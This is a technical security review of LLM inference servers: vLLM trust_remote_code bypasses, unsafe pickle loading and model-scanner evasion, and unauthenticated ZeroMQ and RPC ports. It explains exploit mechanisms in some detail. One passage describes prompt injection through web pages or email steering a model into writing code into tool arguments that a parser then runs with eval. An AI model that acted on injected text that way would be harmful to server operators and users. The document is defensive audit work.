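Some models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, need their own Python code. The auto_map entry in a model's configuration file names the class for the loader to import, which can be in a different repository. vLLM's trust_remote_code setting controls whether this code may run. When an operator sets it to false, a model repository should be able to supply data but no code.

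Researchers reported three ways around the setting, now catalogued under four CVE numbers.

| CVE | Where vLLM ignored the setting | Fixed in | Why earlier fixes did not cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-66448 | A configuration class for one family of vision models | 0.11.1 | It was the first of the four. |
| CVE-2026-22807 | The registry that matches a model to its class | 0.14.0 | The first fix changed the code that loads configurations, and the registry had its own path. |
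| CVE-2026-27893 | Two model files | 0.18.0 | These files passed a fixed value of true to Hugging Face's functions. |
| CVE-2026-4944 | The same two model files | Apparently 0.18.0 | It appears to be a second number for CVE-2026-27893. |

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2015* describes the first flaw. A class called Nemotron_Nano_VL_Config read the auto_map entry, fetched the Python class it named and immediately created an object from it, without checking the setting. An attacker could publish a harmless-looking model whose configuration pointed to malicious code in a second repository, so somebody who inspected only the first repository would have missed it.

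The developers fixed that class, but vLLM's model registry could also fetch code named in auto_map. OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026) explains that the registry went through every auto_map entry at start-up, regardless of the setting. The registry called the same Hugging Face function as the first flaw, but through a small wrapper. An auditor could have found this second path by listing every use of that function and then every use of its wrappers, a simple form of variant analysis.

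The same search would probably have missed the third flaw. According to OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026), the files for the NemotronVL and Kimi K2.5 models called more general Hugging Face functions to load a vision component and an image processor. Both calls set trust_remote_code to true, whatever the operator chose. Neither file had to mention auto_map or import code itself, because Hugging Face's library did that. A rule that flags trust_remote_code hard-coded to true would have found both lines.

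The fix is to pass the operator's actual setting in both places and raise a clear error if the model needs code the operator has not allowed. NVD lists 0.18.0 as the fixed version.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4944* (2026) names the same two files and calls the problem an incomplete fix of the first two flaws. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-4944* (2026) shows that huntr, the bug-hunting community, reserved this number on 26 March 2026, the day NVD received CVE-2026-27893, and published it two months later. CVE-2026-4944 and CVE-2026-27893 almost certainly describe the same flaw, so counting them separately would suggest a bypass that didn't happen. INCIBE's record also classifies the flaw as path traversal, which does not match the description.

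According to their advisories, the second and third flaws both date back to version 0.10.1, before the first fix. No repository code is supposed to run when the setting is false. Searching for every way around that rule at the time of the first fix could have spared operators several months of exposure.

Developers can also test whether turning the setting off prevents code shipped with a model from running. They could make a small test model for each supported family, add a Python file that only leaves a harmless marker, and load the model with the setting off. If the marker appears, the test fails. The test would have to cover secondary components such as image processors, and developers would need to add a case for every new model.

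Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* advises operators to load only trusted models and to restrict access to outside repositories. Blocking downloads would have kept vLLM from fetching and running remote code, but the registry flaw also let it run code from a local directory. An operator who copied an untrusted model onto the server and then disconnected the server from the network would still have been exposed.

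A model can also carry code in its weights if they are in pickle format, but trust_remote_code governs the separate Python files.

### Model output as untrusted input

CVE-2025-9141 was a vulnerability in vLLM's tool-call parser for Qwen3-Coder, a coding model. The arguments of a tool call arrive as text, and the parser must convert each one to the right type, such as a number or a list. When it did not recognise the type, it used eval, a Python function that runs text as code, so the model's output could run commands on the server.

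The project's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026), lists three conditions for exploiting the flaw: the operator had enabled automatic tool calls, the operator had selected the Qwen3-Coder parser, and the argument's type was missing or unrecognized. The flaw affected vLLM versions 0.10.0 and 0.10.1. The developers published the advisory and a fix, version 0.10.1.1, in August 2025.

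The parser only needs to read the argument as data. A JSON parser can build numbers, lists and text without running code, and the server can leave an argument of unknown type as plain text.

The advisory describes the attacker as an authenticated user who gets the model to put code in a tool argument. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* rates the flaw important but not critical because the attacker needs valid credentials. That is reasonable if only the user's own prompt influences the model. If the model also reads web pages or email, whoever wrote them can try to influence its answer through prompt injection without an account. The attack would still require an application that offers the model a tool with an unrecognised argument type.

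Auditors need to treat a model's output as untrusted input even when they trust the model, because the output can contain text from anyone whose words were in the prompt. This includes any file names, web addresses and database queries that the model writes.

Source-to-sink tools can lose track of attacker-supplied data when it passes through a model. Such a tool may follow the text of an HTTP request until vLLM turns it into tokens for the GPU. The answer comes back as new numbers, and no assignment in the code links them to the prompt. Unless the auditor lists generated text as a separate source, the tool may miss the path from an attacker to eval, even though a simple text search for eval would find the call.

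An automated reviewer may have found the flaw before release. Wiz's AI-generated page *CVE-2025-9141* reports that Google's Gemini review bot called the line a critical vulnerability and that the project merged the code unchanged. If that is right, the project needed a rule against merging code with unresolved serious warnings.

### What an extension review can miss

Many extensions are private. A company may write a plugin for its own accounts system and never publish it, so outside researchers cannot examine it and it will not appear in public CVE records. An audit of vLLM or Triton does not cover that plugin. Only someone with access to the installation can review the plugin, and its author may be the only person who understands it.

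Code can also change after an auditor approves it. vLLM's list of permitted plugins identifies them only by name, so if a plugin's author releases a harmful update, the list will still permit it. The same problem affects a model whose configuration points to code in another repository, because that repository's owner can replace the code. Operators can record the exact version and a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes) and refuse anything that does not match. They then also have to approve security fixes, which can delay those fixes.

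Some problems appear only when extensions run together. vLLM lets two endpoint plugins claim the same web address and gives it to the one that registers later, so a plugin that checks callers carefully could lose its address to one that doesn't. vLLM's guide suggests giving plugin addresses their own prefix and inspecting the server's list of addresses after start-up.

An endpoint plugin may also have a second part in the engine, which its author registers separately as a general plugin. Approving the web part does not limit what the engine part does, so both need review.

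A flaw in one native backend can make a flaw in another easier to exploit. Ventuzelo and Benazzouz found that a malicious PyTorch model could make Triton reveal where the C library was in memory. Operating systems randomise this location to make memory errors harder to exploit. If another backend in the same process had such an error, the leaked address would help an attacker exploit it. A reviewer who examined each backend separately might rate both flaws as low severity.

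Ten extensions form 45 pairs, and load order can matter too, so auditors can rarely test every combination. They usually concentrate on extensions that share an address, a process or a memory region. Removing unused extensions helps more than testing them, but is not always simple. Wiz's researchers note that several other Triton backends depend on the Python backend, so an operator who serves no Python models may still be running it.

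## Whose fault is a malicious model file?

Operators can turn off trust_remote_code to keep a model's Python files from running, but the server still has to read the model's weights, settings and chat template. Practitioners disagree about whether the server has a flaw if a hostile file takes it over at that point. Some developers hold that a model is a program, so anyone who loads a stranger's model has chosen to run a stranger's code. On that view, an audit can exclude hostile model files. Others reply that people load strangers' models every day, and that a loader should handle a malicious file safely, just as an image viewer should handle a malicious image safely.

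The answer depends partly on the file format, because some formats let the file choose which code runs and others don't.

### How pickle and safetensors load

A pickle file is a list of instructions for a small interpreter built into Python. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that most of the instructions build plain values, such as numbers and lists, on a stack. One instruction imports a Python function or class by name. Another takes a function and its arguments from the stack, calls the function and puts the result back.

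Harmless model files also contain instructions to call functions during loading. The programmer of a tensor class can specify a function that rebuilds each tensor, and pickle writes that function's name and arguments into the file. But the format doesn't limit which functions a file may name, so an attacker can name one that runs system commands. Python calls it during loading, before the server has a finished object to inspect and before anyone has sent a prompt.

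Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 as a safer alternative to pickle. The first eight bytes of a safetensors file give the length of the header. The header is JSON text that lists each tensor's name, number type and shape, and the start and end positions of its data. The raw numbers follow. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so the loader only has to parse the header and read the numbers.

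Safetensors prevents a file from requesting code execution, but the programs that read the file can still contain mistakes, so the loader must check the header. For example, a tensor of 2 × 3 four-byte numbers takes 24 bytes, so its end position must be 24 more than its start position, and both must lie inside the file. A loader written in C that skips these checks could read past the end of its memory, as in the GGUF overflows.

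In 2023 Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI had the consultancy Trail of Bits review the safetensors library. The reviewers found no flaw that let a file run code, but they found vague passages in the format's specification and missing checks that allowed polyglots, files that are valid in two formats at once. These are risky because a scanner may inspect the file as one format while another program opens it as the other. The developers clarified the specification, made the loader reject files with unused gaps in their data, and added tests. The review is good evidence about the library as it stood in 2023, but it did not cover the servers that use it.

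A safetensors file contains only weights, so the code that defines the model must come from elsewhere. vLLM includes that code for many popular models. For others, the operator may have to run Python from the model's repository, which brings back the risk of running malicious code.

### The case that a model is a program

The developers of PyTorch write in the security policy for version 2.6.0 that "Pytorch models are programs". They advise users to run untrusted models in a sandbox, and they do not consider any of the risks in that part of the policy to be vulnerabilities in PyTorch. vLLM's security policy refers readers to PyTorch's for advice on models. The vLLM security guide covers networks, plugins and cache directories in detail but does not list model files that the server can load safely.

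The fullest written argument comes from the developers of TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library. A TensorFlow model is a graph of operations that the library runs. These operations are so powerful that users should assume an untrusted graph can run any code. Someone who supplies a malicious graph therefore gains nothing from a memory error, so the developers treat memory corruption in an operation as a security issue only if an attacker can exploit it through a harmless, production-grade model. The same reasoning applied to Triton, where a command injection added little for anyone who could already load a Python model.

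Repairing a loader stops only the flaws that somebody has found, while a sandbox limits the damage from the rest. If developers promised that their loader was safe, some users would probably stop using a sandbox, and the next flaw would hurt them more. TensorFlow's developers also say that there are currently no good ways to detect malicious models, so they cannot offer a check to replace the sandbox.

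### The case for holding loaders responsible

Loading other people's models is the normal use of an inference server. In March 2025 Kellas and colleagues examined 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. About 45% contained pickle files, and people downloaded those repositories more than 2.1 billion times a month. Over 400 million of those downloads came from repositories that offered no other format, so users who wanted those models could not choose a safer file. Advice to use a sandbox helps only if most users follow it.

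Even in a sandbox, a hostile model can read users' prompts, as extension code can. It can often also read a password for the storage that holds the server's models.

The argument that a model is a program also fits some formats badly. The weights and sizes in a GGUF file contain no commands. If a false size lets an attacker run code, the cause is a missing check in the loader. A user who opens a table of numbers has not agreed to run anything. Developers of image and video decoders have long had to accept the same reasoning for their own formats.

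Server developers often accept responsibility for malicious model files too. The llama.cpp project published an advisory for the GGUF overflow, although its maintainers tell users to run untrusted models in a sandbox. vLLM's developers have issued advisories for malicious weights that could run code and for ways to bypass trust_remote_code.

### Loaders that advertised safety

In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues tested whether loaders that claim to be secure are. They compared the formats that five machine learning libraries recommend and picked out two that restore a complete model while advertising protection: Keras, which has a setting called safe_mode, and Skops, which saves scikit-learn models. Both store the model's structure as JSON. The researchers read the loading code by hand and found six flaws, each of which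 let a malicious file run code.

| Flaw | Root cause | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, CVE-2025-1550 | A model's JSON could name an unsafe Python function as one of its layers, and Keras would call it. | Keras accepts only a short list of trusted modules. |
| Keras, CVE-2025-9906 | A model could call Keras's own internal functions, including one that turned safe mode off. | Keras restricts the kinds of object a model can use and blocks several internal functions. |
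| Keras, CVE-2025-9905 | Keras silently ignored safe_mode when it loaded files in an older format. | Keras applies the setting to the older format too. |
| Skops, CVE-2025-54413 | Skops checked the stated type of an object but not which of its attributes the file asked for. | Skops checks that the type is true and shows the attribute to the user for approval. |
| Skops, CVE-2025-54412 | Skops checked a function's full name but used only part of it to choose the function. | Skops requires the rest of the name to match. |
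| Skops, CVE-2025-54886 | A tool for documenting models silently switched to a pickle-based loader if the file was not in Skops's format. | The tool refuses unless the user has explicitly allowed pickle. |

Keras and Skops used JSON text to list Python objects to build and functions to call, which made it a program in much the same sense as a pickle file. The ONNX format is more restrictive because a model can normally use only a fixed set of mathematical operators. An auditor can tell little from a format's name and therefore needs to find out what the loader does with the file's contents.

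Google's security team, which handles reports for Keras, and Keras's own developers responded differently to the report on Keras's older format. The security team marked it as infeasible to fix and told the researchers that it would no longer treat safe_mode as a security boundary and that "a truly safe_mode in Python for this isn't really possible". The researchers then went to Keras's developers, who accepted the report and changed the code. Google still issued a CVE number for the flaw.

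Google's team has a good argument about formats this flexible. The second Keras flaw got around the fix for the first by reusing functions inside Keras's own trusted modules, which suggests that even a short list of permitted modules can leave an attacker something harmful to call. But Keras's developers chose the setting's name and offered it to users, so by their own standard it was a defect when the setting silently did nothing.

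Digregorio and colleagues also asked 53 people with experience of loading or sharing models how comfortable they would be running certain lines of code. With safe_mode off, the average comfort rating for Keras was 4.5 out of 10, and 44 people worried that the model might run code of its own. With safe_mode on, the average rose to 7.8 and only eight people had that worry. For PyTorch, the restricted option raised the average from 5.9 to 7.0. The researchers recruited people through social media and personal contact, so the numbers are a rough guide. Some of the extra comfort was justified, because safe_mode does block the simplest attack. Still, a warning in a security policy is unlikely to reach many users if the setting they are using has "safe" in its name.

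Keras and Skops are libraries, not inference servers, so their flaws matter to a server audit mainly as evidence of how easily a promise about flexible formats can fail.

### Flaws in servers that load model files

Sen, Longoria and Liu, in *LIMA*, looked at the servers themselves. They collected 60 published flaws in llama.cpp, vLLM, Ollama and LocalAI, a server that puts one interface in front of several engines. They classed 25 of the 60 as attacks through model files:

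- 11 were memory errors in llama.cpp's reading of GGUF files.
- Seven let a malformed file crash or stall Ollama.
- Four involved Ollama's handling of model downloads, including path traversal and the theft of a login token.
- Three let content in a model run code, through pickled weights or a chat template.

Only the last three fit the description of a model as a program. The other 22 came from ordinary programming errors in handling sizes, file names and downloads. Wang and colleagues' larger collection also included many flaws in the handling of model files and prompt templates. But these counts probably understate how often malicious models run code, because nobody assigns a CVE number when a project's developers regard running a model's code as intended behaviour.

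The fixes for the memory errors were usually tiny, often just a size limit or one check on a header field. This weakens the objection that defending against hostile files is too much work for volunteers. But finding every missing check takes much more work, as the repeated GGUF overflows showed.

Sen and colleagues found that the same mistakes recur in different programming languages. In 2024 llama.cpp's developers fixed an overflow involving the number of metadata entries in a GGUF file. LocalAI reads GGUF with a separate library written in Go, which never had that overflow but did not check the number of entries either. When the researchers gave LocalAI a small file with a stated count of more than four billion entries, it tried to reserve memory for all of them and the operating system killed the server. The general remedy is to compare the stated count with the size of the file, or with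 a fixed limit, before reserving any memory.

They also found that Ollama had almost the same error as llama.cpp's vocabulary loader. A conversion made a very large text length negative, so the length passed the size check. Go then stopped the program before memory could be corrupted. The fix is to check the length before converting it.

These flaws came from a testing tool that the researchers built from the patterns in their collection. It found seven new flaws with 33 tests in about four minutes. Four of the seven involved model files, two in Ollama and two in LocalAI. Finding so many with so little testing suggests that nobody had systematically tried old GGUF flaws on newer parsers. All the model files tested were GGUF, so the results are no evidence of memory errors in safetensors loaders.

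One of the LocalAI flaws was that it evaluated expressions in chat templates using a function library that could read the server's environment variables, where operators often keep passwords. An earlier flaw in llama-cpp-python, a package for using llama.cpp from Python, let a template in a GGUF file run code. The package's developers fixed it by evaluating templates in a restricted environment. A GGUF file is mostly data, but its template is a small program, so an auditor has to examine the two parts by different methods.

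### Scanners and restricted loaders

Many people rely on tools to make pickle files safe enough to use. A model scanner examines a file before anyone loads it, usually by comparing the functions it names with a list of dangerous or permitted ones. A restricted loader blocks any function that isn't on an approved list while the file loads. PyTorch has one, enabled by weights_only=True, which has been the default since version 2.6.

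In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) measured how these tools perform against an attacker trying to get past them. They made 3,000 malicious pickle models, 1,000 for each of three methods of hiding an attack, and ran five open-source tools on those models and on 3,000 harmless ones from Hugging Face.

| Tool | Malicious models caught, of 3,000 | Harmless models flagged, of 3,000 |
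|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | 3,000 | 2,834 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 2,039 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | 2,681 | 0 |

Together the tools missed 7,280 of 15,000 attempts, or 48.5%, and 63% of those that used the most effective hiding method. These averages depend heavily on which tools are tested, and the overall miss rate would be about 14% without the two that caught nothing. Fickling caught every attempt but also flagged 94% of the harmless models, so it is not much use in practice. ModelTracer did best overall, but it has to run the model and monitor its behavior, which takes longer and requires a sandbox.

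The researchers tested five scanners used on Hugging Face. They uploaded only a few samples, to avoid filling a public site with malicious models. Four scanners flagged none of the samples, and the fifth flagged two of the three hiding methods.

The attacks also require the victim to install or download something besides the model. Two of the three methods work only if the victim turns off PyTorch's restricted loader as well. An operator who loads only weights, on a server where nobody installs packages at a model author's request, is much less exposed than one would expect from the failure rates.

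Scanner results can also mislead when the scanner doesn't support a file's format. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded test files for their six flaws to Hugging Face, with the company's permission, several weeks after the flaws became public. None of the site's scanners supported the Skops format, yet it labelled two malicious Skops files "Safe". It also labelled Keras models with a harmless custom layer "Unsafe". An audit report should therefore record which formats a scanner can read, since a clean result on any other format is not evidence that the file is safe.

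Kellas and colleagues' PickleBall replaces the fixed list with one tailored to each library. It starts from the library's source code for a model class and finds the types of the class's attributes, then the types of their attributes, and so on. From these it compiles a list of functions and classes that a file may import, and a shorter list of those it may call. A modified version of Python's pickle loader enforces both lists. If a file imports something not on the import list, the loader substitutes a dummy object and raises an error only if the program tries to use it, so a harmless model with an unusual but unused import can still load.

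The researchers tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. It blocked all the malicious models and loaded 79.8% of the harmless ones. PyTorch's restricted loader loaded 22% fewer harmless models. PickleBall added roughly 2.6% to loading time.

PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious files in the test, but none was designed to attack PickleBall itself. Two model scanners had already identified 82 of them on Hugging Face, and the researchers made the other two to get past scanners. Someone who knew PickleBall's lists might find a harmful way to combine the permitted functions, a risk that Kellas and colleagues acknowledge and leave to later research. Pradhan and colleagues did not test PickleBall because someone has to supply the source code and class name for each library, which was impractical for thousands of models.

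The failure to load one harmless model in five is also a security problem, because people turn off protection that gets in their way. The developers of flair, a library for analysing text, turned off PyTorch's restricted loader because their models need functions it doesn't allow. In a sample of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, 15.4% had at least one model that the restricted loader would block.

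PyTorch's developers describe the restricted loader as "secure to our knowledge" but say it has a much larger attack surface than safetensors. Two flaws later justified this caution. vLLM's developers had turned on the restricted loader to stop malicious weights from running code, but according to GitLab's advisory database (2025), this fix did not work with PyTorch versions before 2.6.0 because the loader itself was flawed. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) describes another flaw in the loader, a memory error with a severity score of 8.8. By issuing these advisories, PyTorch's developers treated the restricted loader as a promise of security, even though their policy places the risks of untrusted models on the user.

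The same loader can also receive files from people other than model suppliers. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018* describes a vLLM feature that let API clients send a prompt as an array of numbers. vLLM read the array with the restricted loader, then expanded it to full size without checking that it was valid, so an invalid array could cause data to be written outside the allotted memory. The fix is to validate the array first. The argument that users choose which programs to run does not apply here, because the operator never chose the file. An auditor has to check who can supply each file as well as its format.

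### Putting the promise in writing

An audit can avoid much of this dispute if the developers have stated which files the server should load safely. TensorFlow's developers do this for ordinary inputs. They consider it safe to process untrusted data in PNG, BMP, GIF, WAV, CSV and a few other formats, and tell users to sandbox everything else. A memory error therefore counts as a vulnerability in the PNG decoder but not in the video decoder. An auditor can test the server against this list even if someone disagrees with what is on it.

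llama.cpp's policy is harder to apply. The directories in which the maintainers accept vulnerability reports include the one with the GGUF parser. But the maintainers also exclude every topic in the section on secure use, which covers untrusted models. An overflow that only a malicious GGUF file can trigger is in scope by the first rule and out of scope by the second. The project's advisories suggest that the maintainers usually follow the first, but a researcher can't be sure of this before reporting a flaw.

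A statement for a server that accepts several formats might look like this:

| File | Reasonable promise | What would count as a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Safetensors weights | No file can run code or corrupt memory. | Any memory error or code execution during loading |
| GGUF weights and settings | A bad file produces an error message, and the server keeps running. | An overflow, or a crash that interrupts other users |
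| Pickle weights, restricted loader on | A file can call only the listed functions. | A call to any other function, a memory error, or a case where the restriction silently has no effect |
| Pickle weights, restricted loader off | None. The operator must trust the supplier. | The server uses this mode without the operator's consent |
| Python files in a model repository | None if the operator allows them, and they never run otherwise. | Any path by which they run after the operator has refused them |
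| Chat template | It can arrange text but cannot reach files, passwords or commands. | A template that reads or changes anything outside the conversation |

The rows reflect how much each format has to do. Developers can reasonably guarantee that their software handles numbers and text safely, and the evidence from GGUF suggests that most of the necessary checks take little work. For a format whose purpose is to run the supplier's code, they can guarantee little except that the code runs only when the operator has agreed.

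If the developers have published no such statement, the auditor and the client can write one before testing starts and include it in the report. For any format without a promise, the auditor should then check who can add files in that format to the installation and what a malicious one could reach through the server's account.

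## Must traffic inside the cluster be treated as hostile?

vLLM's developers have put in writing what they promise about internal traffic, and they promise nothing. In vLLM's security guide, they describe all communication between the machines of an installation as insecure by default and require operators to put those machines on an isolated network. An auditor who accepts this rule checks the firewall, and treats a dangerous internal port as a minor problem if no outsider can reach it. Many researchers report the port itself as a critical flaw. They argue that such ports are often open in practice, and that an intruder on one machine can use them to take over the others.

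### The case for relying on the network

A model too large for one machine runs on several, which exchange arrays of numbers throughout each answer. According to vLLM's guide, PyTorch's distributed mode omits an authorization protocol for performance reasons. The performance argument is serious for bulk data. If the link between two machines carried 50 gigabytes a second and one processor core could authenticate 2 gigabytes a second, checking everything on that link would occupy 25 cores.

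Isolation is also simpler. A vLLM installation may include PyTorch, separate cache software and Ray, a framework that spreads Python programs over many machines, and each opens its own ports. One set of firewall rules can cover them all. Without isolation, each project would have to write its own authentication, and operators would have to distribute and replace the keys. Isolation also divides duties clearly, because only the operator knows which machines belong on the network.

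Ray shows why protecting a single channel may achieve little. It is designed so that anyone who can connect to a Ray cluster can run code on any machine in it. vLLM's developers therefore treat the whole cluster as one trust domain. By default, vLLM copies nearly all the main process's environment variables to the workers, including any passwords stored there. Withholding them would not stop someone who can already run code on every machine. Operators who trust the workers less than the main process can list variables that vLLM should not copy, but they need to know that vLLM copies them by default.

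### ShadowMQ

ZeroMQ is a library for sending messages between programs over a network. In the flaws known as ShadowMQ, a server opened a ZeroMQ socket that let other programs connect without checking who they were. The server read messages with recv_pyobj, a function in ZeroMQ's Python version that passes the received bytes to pickle, so a single message could run commands on the server.

Oligo Security found this pattern in 2024 in Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building applications with language models, and then looked for it in other projects. Developers had copied code between projects, sometimes whole files. SGLang's vulnerable file began with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular Max, another inference server, borrowed code from both.

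| Project | CVE | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Meta replaced pickle with JSON in October 2024. |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | The developers made a newer engine, without the flaw, the default. |
| TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | NVIDIA added a check on each message's origin, called an HMAC. |
| Modular Max | CVE-2025-60455 | Modular replaced pickle with msgpack, a compact data format. |
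| SGLang | None at the time | The developers acknowledged the report but made incomplete fixes. |
| Sarathi-Serve, a Microsoft research project | None | Oligo Security reported that it remained vulnerable. |

These fixes protect against different attackers. An HMAC is a short code that the sender computes from the message and a secret key, and the receiver recomputes it before accepting the message. This keeps out a stranger who can reach the port. But legitimate senders must hold the key, so an intruder on one of their machines can sign a malicious pickle message and use it to attack another machine. Meta's and Modular's fixes remove pickle's ability to run code, whoever sends the message. vLLM's new default protects operators who keep it, but does not fix the old engine for those who select it.

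Modular Max was less exposed than its place in the table might suggest. According to GitLab's *Modular Max Serve has Unsafe Deserialization vulnerability*, the flaw affected versions before 25.6 only if the operator had turned on an experimental cache feature.

### The same mistake in 2026

Researchers have repeatedly found open ports that pass incoming data to pickle, often in code for disaggregation. In disaggregation, one group of machines processes prompts and sends the KV cache to another group, which generates the answers. Orca Security found two flaws in SGLang that let anyone who could reach its disaggregation or multimodal generation features run code. In July 2026 another turned up in SGLang's backup system for models spread across machines. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) describes a ZeroMQ socket on an address that other machines can reach, which again passes data to pickle without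 authentication.

VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* explains that LMDeploy, another server with a disaggregation mode, checked the type of each message only after pickle had loaded it. By then, any code in the message had already run. The developers fixed this in version 0.16.0, released in August 2026.

LightLLM, a Python server, had the flaw in two places. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-26220* concerns web addresses that machines use to exchange messages in LightLLM's disaggregation mode. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-90919*, published on 14 September 2026, concerns a separate program, the Config Server. Other parts of the system register at an address on this server, which passed the first message from any caller there to pickle. The second record covers every version up to 1.2.0 and lists no fixed version. Operators should keep the port closed to everything except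 the machines that need it, and the lasting fix is to replace pickle with a plain data format.

LMCache stores KV caches for servers such as vLLM and can run as a separate program that several workers share. On 7 October 2026, the security company JFrog disclosed CVE-2026-105192, a flaw in this shared mode. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reports that when the server read a message sent over ZeroMQ, it unpacked arguments of one type, which were in pickle format, before checking the message's type.

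By default, LMCache accepted connections only from the same machine, so an operator had to choose a routable address before other machines could connect. However, the project's own Kubernetes example configured it to listen on every network interface. The official container images also ran the program as root.

No fix was available when JFrog published its findings, but one was by 16 October. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) lists the changes in version 0.5.6. The developers replaced pickle with MessagePack (msgpack) and a list of permitted types, confined the example deployments to the local machine, and stopped running the containers as root. Someone who reaches the port can no longer use this flaw to run code, but none of these changes adds authentication, so the port still belongs on a private network.

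### Memory errors in llama.cpp's RPC server

An internal port can be unsafe even if it doesn't use pickle. llama.cpp has an optional RPC server that lets one machine send parts of a model's work to another. Its custom binary messages cannot carry Python code, but they include tensor dimensions and memory addresses that the receiving C++ code has to check.

CVE-2026-137567, published on 26 November 2026, is a flaw in the command that copies one tensor to another. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, explains that the server skipped its bounds check if the destination tensor had no elements. The server still copied data to the address in the request, though skipping the check may have looked harmless because an empty tensor takes up no space. According to ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026), a client could get the starting address of a memory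 buffer from the server and then give an earlier address as the destination. This could let the client crash the server or run code on it without a password.

The developers had released a fix, build b12658, two days earlier. The safe rule is to check the destination address of every tensor, including empty ones, and confirm that the source's data fits there before copying.

A similar flaw had appeared in the same component that spring. MITRE's *CVE-2026-34159* (2026) records that the server skipped all bounds checks when the field identifying a tensor's buffer was zero. The developers fixed this in build b8492. The November flaw affects builds from b11450 onwards, so it entered the code after the April fix. In both cases, a zero disabled a check. The developers could have used variant analysis of the first flaw to look for other values that did the same, then applied the same test to new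 code.

Faisal reports that the November flaw was the third critical one in the RPC server in about five weeks. Reports of less serious flaws have sometimes gone without a prompt answer. In August, Intruder's *CVE-2026-78148* (2026) recorded a crash whose proposed fix had not yet been accepted. Debian's *CVE-2026-86317* describes another crash, and the GitHub report of that crash closed automatically because nobody had acted on it.

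The maintainers can reply that they never offered this program for hostile networks. Their documentation calls it a proof of concept, "fragile and insecure", and warns users not to run it on an open network. People who run llama.cpp on one machine do not need it. The documentation gives fair warning about the component as a whole, but an operator with a private network still has to decide how much to trust the other machines on it.

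### Fuzzing the RPC server

*Exploring the Security of the GGML RPC Server* (Rohlf, 2025) reports that, as of July 2025, none of llama.cpp's harnesses in OSS-Fuzz tested the RPC code. Developers may have added one since, so an auditor should check the current list in the OSS-Fuzz repository.

Rohlf showed that a basic fuzzing harness was easy to build. The server's main loop reads commands from a socket, so Rohlf created two connected sockets, wrote the fuzzer's bytes to one and gave the other to the loop. Because everything ran in the same process, the fuzzer could see which code each input reached.

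The fuzzer found crashes almost immediately, but they were of little use to an attacker. Some commands failed if the client sent them in the wrong order. Others read a 64-bit message length from the network and tried to reserve that much memory. Rohlf submitted fixes for the first group and suggested an upper limit on lengths, so that the fuzzer could get past these shallow crashes and look for deeper ones.

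This harness could plausibly have found the flaw that MITRE recorded in April, since fuzzers routinely set fields to zero. It would probably have missed the one recorded in November. To exploit that flaw, a client has to allocate a buffer, read the server's reply, and put values from the reply into the next request. Rohlf's harness writes all its bytes before the server starts reading, so it cannot use a reply. A better harness would be a small client that stores the values it receives, uses them in later commands, and mutates the remaining fields.

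Rohlf also found that the server identified its buffers to clients by their real memory addresses, which makes other memory errors easier to exploit. Rohlf proposed random identifiers instead but warned that other commands leaked addresses too. The November flaw shows that a client could still obtain a buffer's address 16 months later.

### Why isolation fails in practice

vLLM's settings may not let an operator follow vLLM's advice. In March 2025 the project published an advisory for its link to Mooncake, a system that moves KV caches between machines. The link used pickle over ZeroMQ and listened on every network interface, so operators could not restrict it to a private network, according to Corgea's *vLLM Allows Remote Code Execution via Mooncake Integration*. A firewall could still have blocked the port, but only if the operator knew it was open. A month later, *Remote Code Execution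 via Mooncake Integration* (russellb, 2025) announced a similar flaw in the code that received acknowledgements. Version 0.8.5 fixed that flaw.

A different cache link, PyNcclPipe, had a setting for a private address. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567*, PyTorch used that address only when connecting to the service, which listened on every interface regardless of the setting. PyTorch's developers said this was intentional, so vLLM's developers added a workaround that forces the service to use the private address. Before that change, a careful operator could have seen a private address in the configuration and wrongly concluded that outsiders had no access.

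A firewall that blocks only incoming connections also doesn't help if the server connects to the attacker. HOL's *CVE-2026-76850* traces how someone could reach the pickle code in LMDeploy. A client could send an ordinary web request containing an address, by default without a key, and the engine would connect to that address and load whatever came back. The initial report blamed a listening port, but a later review found that the port did not accept messages from outside. Blocking incoming connections to internal ports would therefore not have prevented the attack. The operator would also have had to restrict outgoing connections, and the developers should let only an administrator choose which machines the engine contacts.

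Hostile data can also come from a part of the system that is authorized to send it. According to The Hacker News, a request with a malformed KV cache salt could crash vLLM's engine in installations that used LMCache's shared mode, until vLLM 0.30.0 fixed the problem in September 2026. The attacker did not need access to an internal port. vLLM's guide describes a similar route through the optional tool that runs model-written code. If the tool's container can reach PyTorch's internal ports, someone who influences the model can try to attack them from inside the cluster.

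### Exposure and known attacks

Oligo Security searched for the distinctive opening bytes of a ZeroMQ connection and found thousands of sockets open to the internet. Some clearly belonged to inference servers in production. But many programs unrelated to machine learning also use ZeroMQ, and Oligo Security did not say how many of the sockets passed data to pickle. The search shows that operators leave such ports open, but not how often this happens in inference clusters.

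There is less evidence of attacks. Faisal found no reported exploitation of the llama.cpp flaw as of late November 2026. The Hacker News notes that JFrog gave LMCache operators no way to tell whether someone had already attacked a server, so a lack of reports about LMCache is only weak evidence that no attacks occurred.

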